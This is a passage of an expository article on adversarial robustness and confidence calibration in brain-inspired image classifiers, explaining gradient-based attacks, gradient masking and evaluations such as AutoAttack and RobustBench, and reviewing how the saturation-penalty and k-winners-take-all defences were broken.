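# Adversarial robustness and confidence calibration in brain-inspired neural networks

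## What is compared and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has slightly altered its inputs to make it fail. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) recounts an early example that involves both. Christian Szegedy and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a truck, and AlexNet, an early deep network for images, classified the result as an ostrich with high probability, although the photograph looked unchanged to a human observer.

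Because such noise barely affects people, many researchers have built some of the brain's mechanisms into neural networks. Some report that the resulting networks resist attack better than ordinary ones, and a few report that their confidence is more accurate. Nearly all of the evidence comes from image classification, and two labelled image datasets recur throughout it. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

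### What counts as brain-inspired

All artificial neural networks are partly inspired by biology, so the term "brain-inspired" needs a narrower definition. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and then pools the results over neighbouring positions. Mumuni and Mumuni liken the filters to the simple cells of the visual cortex and the pooling to its complex cells. Every convolutional network shares this resemblance, so it cannot distinguish brain-inspired networks from the rest.

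A standard network is a convolutional network or a vision transformer (which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another) that its designers train by backpropagation on clean, meaning unaltered, images, with no biological mechanism added. A brain-inspired network has units, wiring, input processing or a training signal that its designers deliberately modelled on biology, beyond what standard networks already share. The main mechanisms are these:

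- Front ends modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, pass the image through a fixed bank of filters, in some versions with random noise, before an ordinary network classifies it.
- Training on neural recordings adds a penalty that pulls a network's internal activity towards activity that experimenters recorded in a real visual cortex.
- Spiking networks exchange all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps, where a standard unit passes on a single real number.
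- Feedback networks send signals from later layers back to earlier ones; in predictive coding those signals are predictions, and the errors in them drive the next update.
- Multi-view networks classify several blurred or shifted copies of an image and combine the results, on the model of a moving eye whose sharpness falls off away from the centre of gaze.
- Oscillator networks replace the unit's number with a rotating vector that tends to synchronise with the vectors it connects to. AKOrN, which Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced, is one case, and the oscillatory predictive learning of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is another.

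Whether a method counts as brain-inspired depends partly on its designer's intent. A blur filter counts as brain-inspired if its designer based it on the retina and as ordinary preprocessing otherwise, even though its effect on the image is the same.

### Perturbations and budgets

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Let $y$ be its true class and $f(x)$ the class that the network assigns to it. An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ such that

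$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and the norm fixes how to measure the size of the change. The two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

Ordinary image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the L-infinity norm, therefore lets every channel of every pixel change by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of its range. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, or about 1.6%.

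The L2 norm limits the total change instead. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under the common L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 0.009, a little over 2 levels, or change a single value by half its range. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times that budget. Robustness figures under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable, and a network that stays accurate at 2/255 may lose most of its accuracy at 8/255.

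A threat model specifies the norm used to measure perturbations, the maximum perturbation size (the budget) and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and gradients. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box tests are useful because a defence that works only while the weights are secret has not made the network less sensitive to perturbations.

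### From one step to many

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that the attacker now wants to push up. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_xL(x,y).$$

Under an L-infinity budget the attacker chooses each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when every term is as large as it can be, so $\delta_i$ should be $+\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative:

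$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Under an L2 budget the same reasoning gives a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight along the gradient, $\delta=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$.

For example, a classifier with two inputs and the score $s=3x_1-2x_2-0.3$ assigns class A when $s$ is positive and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A and has a score of 0.2, so the classifier is correct. The logistic loss for class A is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and its gradient with respect to the input is $-(3,-2)/(1+e^{s})$, which is about (−1.35, 0.90) here. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ it lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.45, 0.55). The new score is 1.35 − 1.10 − 0.30 = −0.05, so the classifier now assigns class B.

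The score fell by 0.25, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 2. An L2 step with the same $\varepsilon$ lowers it by only $0.05\sqrt{13}\approx0.18$ and leaves the answer at class A. Images are easy to attack because this sum has so many terms. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights for each score, so changing every input value by 8/255, too little to notice, can shift a score by about 96 times the average absolute weight.

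A deep network is not linear, and its gradient at $x$ describes it well only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. In the two-input example with $\alpha=0.02$, the first step reaches (0.48, 0.52) and the second (0.46, 0.54). The third would reach (0.44, 0.56), but clipping brings it back to (0.45, 0.55). FGSM reaches the same point because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. On a deep network the gradient does change direction, so PGD usually finds perturbations that FGSM misses. Attackers often run PGD several times,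 starting each run from a random point inside the budget.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. It is a poor guide to robustness because, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* points out, a network can score well on a test set without having learned robust features. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is used to estimate the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget would cause an error. Measured robust accuracy can overstate that share but never understate it, because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, whereas a successful attack proves that one exists.

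In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one defended network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 58% under a basic PGD attack and 52% under two stronger variants of PGD run one after the other. The difference is only three images, but it came entirely from the change of attack.

It can be much larger. Multiplying every number in the two-input classifier by 1,000 leaves all its answers the same, and the perturbation found above still flips the input to class B. But the gradient now contains the factor $1/(1+e^{200})$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM has no sign to follow and the input doesn't change. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which gradients are misleading or useless to the attacker although adversarial perturbations still exist.

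Testing with weak attacks can also produce the wrong ranking of defences. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), a defence called MMA had the highest robust accuracy under some attacks on several datasets, but it trailed the paper's own method by 5.9 to 12.2 points under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

### Adversarial training and what it reaches

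The most successful defence so far has nothing to do with the brain. Adversarial training perturbs the training images while training goes on and fits the network to the perturbed versions. *AdaGAT* (2025) describes its origin in terms of min-max optimisation, which in symbols is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In practice a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum for each batch of images, and an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch then lowers the loss. Ten PGD steps mean ten extra passes forwards and backwards through the network, so training costs roughly eleven times as much.

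RobustBench lists each model's best known robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. The table compares the leading RobustBench models with undefended networks.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| | WideResNet-34-10, adversarially trained (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
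| | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50, undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | Swin-L, adversarially trained (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These are the best listed results, and better ones may exist elsewhere. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

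In the table, the leading robust models lose about one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gain two on ImageNet, but they are much larger than the undefended networks beside them, and the CIFAR-10 leader also trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended network of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 matches are approximate because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact architecture, but the exact matches alone give a similar loss of 7.92 points.

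The leaderboard also shows that the gains from some add-ons disappeared under further attacks. MeanSparse filters the internal signals of a network that has already had adversarial training. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 leader raised the score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that took account of the filter cut the score to 73.10%. Adding a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, raised another network's robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but perturbations computed on the original network reduced it to 64.20%. The original networks may not have faced equally tailored attacks, so the small net losses mean little. The disappearance of the gains matters more, because many brain-inspired mechanisms are also additions to an otherwise ordinary network.

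Most brain-inspired networks are ineligible for this leaderboard. Croce and colleagues admit only defences that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They set these rules because defences that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. A spike has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, some cortical front ends add random noise, and some predictive-coding networks minimise an error every time they classify an image. For such networks, the evidence comes from whichever attacks their developers or later critics chose to run.

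A network can overfit to the attack used in its adversarial training, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes, so a proper test combines several attacks. Robustness within one norm also doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. Croce and colleagues put heavy artificial fog on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common corruptions in their benchmark.

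### Calibration

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores $z_k$, one for each class, into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers serves as the network's confidence in its answer. If the network is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

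$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.60. If 48 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.80, which is 0.15 below their confidence. If 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 0.60, the same as their confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 points when a paper gives it as a percentage.

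A network can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" with confidence 0.10 has an ECE of zero, because a tenth of the test images are cats. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a network is too confident or too cautious.

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

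$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_je^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. After training, practitioners fit $T$ on labelled images that the network did not train on, usually by minimising the log loss. If the example above has two classes, $T=2.12$ lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.80, which matches the accuracy of that bin. It also lowers the confidence of 0.60, which already matched its bin's accuracy, to about 0.55. The ECE drops from 0.09 to about 0.02. A single $T$ cannot correct every bin, but fitting it takes little computation, and a claim that some biological mechanism improves calibration is weak unless $T$ was also fitted for the standard network in the comparison. Even then, a $T$ fitted on clean images may be wrong for corrupted ones.

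Temperature scaling also shows that robustness and calibration are separate properties. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the network's answer to any image, clean or perturbed, stays the same. Calibration can therefore improve greatly while true robustness doesn't change. ECE is an average over the images in a test set, while robustness depends on the worst image within a small distance of each of them. A network's confidence can match its accuracy on average even if every test image has an adversarial perturbation nearby.

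In a small sample of three standard networks that Miyato and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the one with by far the most adversarial robustness was the worst calibrated. This adversarially trained network, from the top of RobustBench, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.5 points on images with common corruptions. An undefended ResNet-18 had an ECE of 8.9 and a network built to withstand corruptions had 4.8, both with a robust accuracy of zero. Miyato and colleagues' own oscillator networks had the lowest calibration error in the comparison.

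### A fair comparison

A brain-inspired network usually differs from the standard network it is compared with in more than the biological mechanism, so any gain in robustness or calibration may come from the other differences.

Robustness comparisons should first match networks on clean accuracy, because a network can gain robust accuracy just by responding less to its inputs in general. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image keeps its 10% accuracy under any attack, while an undefended network falls to zero. Adversarial training provides a rough reference point for how much robustness a given loss of clean accuracy can bring. In Bunzel's collection, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models lost 7.59 points of clean accuracy on average and had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. A brain-inspired network that loses eight points of clean accuracy and reaches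 20% robust accuracy does poorly by that standard, even though it improves on the undefended network.

Training data can matter as much as the defence. RobustBench has two entries for a WideResNet-70-16 from the same paper. The model trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the one trained without it. This difference is larger than the improvement from many new methods.

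Augmentation (cropping, flipping, blurring or otherwise varying the training images) also needs to match between the networks being compared. If a network processes blurred and shifted copies of each image, the right control is a standard network trained on copies with the same blur and shifts. Without that control, we can't tell whether the retina-like design helped or whether blur alone would have had the same effect.

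Added noise complicates a comparison in two ways. Noise during training can make any network less sensitive to small changes, so the standard network should be trained with the same kind and amount of noise. Noise during testing changes the gradient on every run, so an attacker who computes it only once may follow a bad direction. A failed attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if it averaged gradients over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

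## Attack methods and two early defences they broke

Gradient masking is a common reason attacks miss adversarial perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the better known of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or roughly 8/255.

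### Unusable gradients and their remedies

Most attackers try to raise the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the true class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score, or logit, of class $i$. When the network is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the terms then nearly vanish, and rounding can turn them into exact zeros. This is what happens to the two-input classifier of the previous section when its score is multiplied by 1,000.

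The remedy is to change what the attack maximises. Dividing all the logits by a constant above 1, as in temperature scaling, moves $p_y$ away from 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this to a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero in almost every entry, and PGD, which had barely worked before, became much more effective. They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

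$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is the true one, the DLR is −3/8, and multiplying all three logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The DLR is positive only when another class has a larger logit than the true one. On the network with the zero gradients, an attack on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, less than two percentage points below clean accuracy. An attack on a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

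A gradient can also be missing because a step in the network has no useful derivative. Suppose the two-input classifier, with its score of $3x_1-2x_2-0.3$, first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative there is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the network unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the problematic step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the identity function is a good enough substitute. The gradient then depends on the weights 3 and −2, and with a budget of 0.06 FGSM moves the input (0.5, 0.5) to (0.44, 0.56). The classifier rounds this to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is −0.3, and switches from class A to class B.

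BPDA uses the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, their attacks either failed or became many times less effective. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. Researchers who train spiking networks use much the same technique, called surrogate gradients.

For networks that add noise while they classify, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ runs, each with its own random draw $r_i$:

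$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

The attacker needs to know how the network generates its noise but not which draw it will make next. The number of runs needed depends on the amount of noise. If the noise in one entry of the gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation four times the entry's true size, a single run gives the right sign 60% of the time. Averaging over 20 runs raises this to 87%, and averaging over 100 runs raises it to more than 99%.

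Averaging doesn't help an attack with the wrong objective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits shift suspiciously. Its designers had tried PGD with EOT and found that few perturbed images got through. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested. But PGD pushes the network to an unusually high confidence in the wrong class, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbed images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging this objective over the noise, and the detector caught none of them.

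Finally, a gradient can vanish over many steps. Some defences process an image in a loop, where each output is the next input, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by another factor for every pass. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Athalye and colleagues use a change of variables to avoid backpropagating through the loop, $g$. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ instead of over images. BPDA is an alternative when the loop changes the image only a little, since the attacker can then treat the loop as the identity in the backward pass.

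### AutoAttack, Square Attack and transfer attacks

PGD has settings, and a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to choose them. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
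- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times.

Auto-PGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in how it sets the step size. It starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This lets it explore the whole permitted region with large steps before refining the best candidate with smaller ones.

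Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so saturated, broken or vanishing gradients do not affect it. It picks a random square patch of the image, shifts the patch's colours as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the scores move towards an error.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. On other networks, accuracy was up to 59 points higher under FAB than under the best attack, and up to 70 points higher under Square. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random behaviour, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten points.

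Networks with random behaviour need a different version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step of Auto-PGD and, in Square Attack, measured each change by its average effect over 20 runs. They dropped FAB because it stops so close to the boundary between two classes that fresh noise can make the network classify the image correctly again. The "rand" setting of the AutoAttack software runs only the two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks, with the same averaging. Twenty gradients may be too few for a very noisy network, since in the example above they would still leave 13% of the signs wrong. Buntender notes in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack also uses a single run to check whether a perturbation has worked. One chance error can therefore end the search, although the network may classify the same perturbed image correctly the next time.

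In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute network and then tries them on the target, without querying the target during the search. Transfer attacks take little compute, and papers often use them to test against an attacker without access to the weights, but they are a poor test of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random weights. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Decision-based attacks are a better choice for an attacker with little access. They use only the network's final answer, but they query the target itself and can match gradient-based attacks if they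 run for long enough.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than PGD, which suggests that PGD is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one of another class.
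- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more random points inside the budget, finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack noticeably more successful.

Any of these five signs is good evidence of masking, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the list may not cover every case. Researchers still began to treat networks that showed none of the signs as free of masking, particularly when proposing defences that inject noise. In 2022 a group at ETH Zurich gave a counterexample and concluded that the list can't rule out masking as the main source of a network's apparent robustness. Most of the signs also depend on how strong the other attacks are. For example, a weak transfer attack will nearly always do worse than PGD, even on a network with heavily masked gradients.

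### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from dendrites, the branched fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. A standard unit adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, so small changes to those inputs can shift its output as easily as they shift the output of the linear classifiers in the previous section. Real dendrites contain active channels that behave like switches, so a neuron can add only about ten to a few hundred inputs linearly. Much of the dendritic tree is therefore either far below or far above its threshold, where a small change in the input has little effect on it.

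Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks with a penalty that pushes every unit into the flat part of its response curve, where it is saturated:

$$\lambda\sum_l\sum_i\phi_c(h_i^l).$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the total input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, $\phi_c$ measures how far the unit is from saturation, and $\lambda$ rises gradually during training. For a ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, $\phi_c(h)$ is $\max(0,h)$. For a sigmoid unit, whose output $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$ runs from 0 to 1, $\phi_c(h)$ is the slope of the curve, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$.

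They tested the networks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. That budget is far larger than the usual one for CIFAR-10, but the digits remain legible. The table lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under FGSM.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
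| Three-layer ReLU | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

On these figures, the saturated networks did better than adversarially trained ones, although they were not trained on perturbed images. Stronger attacks seemed to fail too. Nayebi and Ganguli ran 30 million steps of gradient descent without getting a saturated network to classify a 3 as a 7. They also tried L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. In most attempts it did not fool the saturated network within 1,000 steps, but it fooled the ordinary network every time.

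They gave two explanations. One is geometric. As they moved an image gradually from one digit to another, the saturated network's output stayed almost constant over long stretches and then changed abruptly, whereas an ordinary network's output changed more smoothly. The other concerns the weights, most of which were close to zero in the saturated networks while a few were very large. For a linear classifier that compares an image with two orthogonal prototypes $w_1$ and $w_2$, the smallest L-infinity budget that turns $w_1$ itself into an error is

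$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Concentrating the weights lowers that sum: a hundred weights of 0.1 have an L2 norm of 1 and an absolute sum of 10, while a single weight of 1 has the same L2 norm and an absolute sum of 1. Relative to the typical size of an input value, random weights with heavy tails raised the threshold by almost 40% over normally distributed ones, and weights drawn from a saturated layer raised it by as much as 300% over weights from the corresponding ordinary layer.

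The argument about weights doesn't depend on gradients and may be sound for linear classifiers. The geometric argument is weaker, because where the output is flat, the gradient is near zero whether the next abrupt change is far away or well within the perturbation allowed. The penalty also makes that distance hard to check. On sigmoid units it directly lowers the slope by which backpropagation multiplies the gradient, so the gradient would shrink even if the network became no more stable. The failure of 30 million attack steps with no stated limit on the perturbation also matches one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed a year later.

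Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own three-layer networks with the penalty and got similar results under FGSM. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the original image unchanged and the test recorded a correct answer.

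Brendel and Bethge solved this by computing the gradient on a slightly softened copy of the network. They multiplied the input of each sigmoid by a gain below 1, which makes the curve less steep. At an input of 20, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid's output to exactly 1 and its slope to zero. With a gain of 0.2, the output is still 0.98, but the slope is about 0.0035, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. They ran FGSM on the softened network and gave the resulting images to the original one, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the saturated part was the final softmax, so they scaled down the last layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

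A single gradient step was thus enough once the arithmetic worked, which makes the geometric explanation unlikely. However, Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they couldn't be certain the attack would work on the original networks. Their comment also covers only the three-layer networks, not the convolutional one, for which Nayebi and Ganguli had reported the highest figure.

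### k-winners-take-all

In many neural circuits, active neurons inhibit their neighbours, so that only the most strongly driven stay active. Models of this competition go back to the 1980s. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, turned it into an activation function that takes the place of ReLU in an otherwise ordinary network. It looks at all the outputs of a layer together, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

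$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j&\text{if }y_j\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest entries of }y,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer sets $\gamma$, the share of units that stay active, and $k$ follows from $\gamma$ and the size of each layer. With $\gamma=0.1$, one unit in ten stays active.

The function is discontinuous. If a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 and $k$ is 2, the function keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. If a tiny change to the image swaps the values of the second and third, the second drops from 0.80 to zero and the third jumps from zero to 0.80. The next layer weights those two units differently, so the change can alter which units win there and in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input's direction will very probably change the set of winners. Almost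 any step an attacker takes therefore crosses a discontinuity, and the gradient from before the step no longer applies. They argued that training still works because different images activate largely separate sets of units, so a change to the weights disturbs only a few images at a time.

Xiao and colleagues designed the defence to mask gradients. They knew of BPDA but expected it to fail, because they knew of no smooth approximation to the function and the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

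They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, taking robust accuracy as the lowest accuracy under several attacks. Without adversarial training, the new activation raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 13.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 89.3%. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 50.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. They also checked whether any attack without access to the weights beat a white-box one, which would be a sign of masking. None did, but the only such attacks they ran were transfer attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of attacks that don't use a network's weights, calls their transfer test weak, notes that it was not adaptive, and adds that they never considered an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

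Tramèr and colleagues found other gaps in the evaluation. The white-box attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Attacks built to minimise the L2 norm had come within a few points of attacks built for the L-infinity norm, when they should have done much worse under the test's L-infinity budget.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from a clean image and saw plateaus separated by jumps, even though the input changed by at most 0.1% of its range. Each gradient was correct on its own plateau but nearly useless beyond it.

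The attack therefore had to measure how the loss changed over a region about as wide as the budget. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs of opposite sign, and used them to estimate the average gradient around the current image. Averaging largely cancels the random jumps in the loss but preserves any overall trend. EOT uses the same idea, except that here the attacker supplies the noise and the network is not random. The attack is simple but needs a lot of computation, about two million evaluations per image for 100 steps.

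Accuracy fell to 0% for the network without adversarial training and to 0.16% for the one with it. A ReLU network with the same adversarial training had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, so the new activation removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. A likely reason is that masked gradients kept PGD from finding damaging perturbations during training, so the network never learned to resist them.

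AutoAttack, which contains nothing designed for k-winners-take-all, also exposed the problem. Croce and Hein ran it on a network from Xiao and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%:

| Attack at budget 0.031 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

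Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, did much better than any of the three gradient-based attacks, and FAB found no adversarial examples. This is the sign of gradient masking that Xiao and colleagues had looked for with transfer attacks and missed. But AutoAttack still left the network with 18.50% accuracy, well above the 0.16% left by the attack designed for its mechanism. The two tests may not have used exactly the same network, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests how much AutoAttack can overstate a network's robustness.

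### Tests that a claim of robustness should pass

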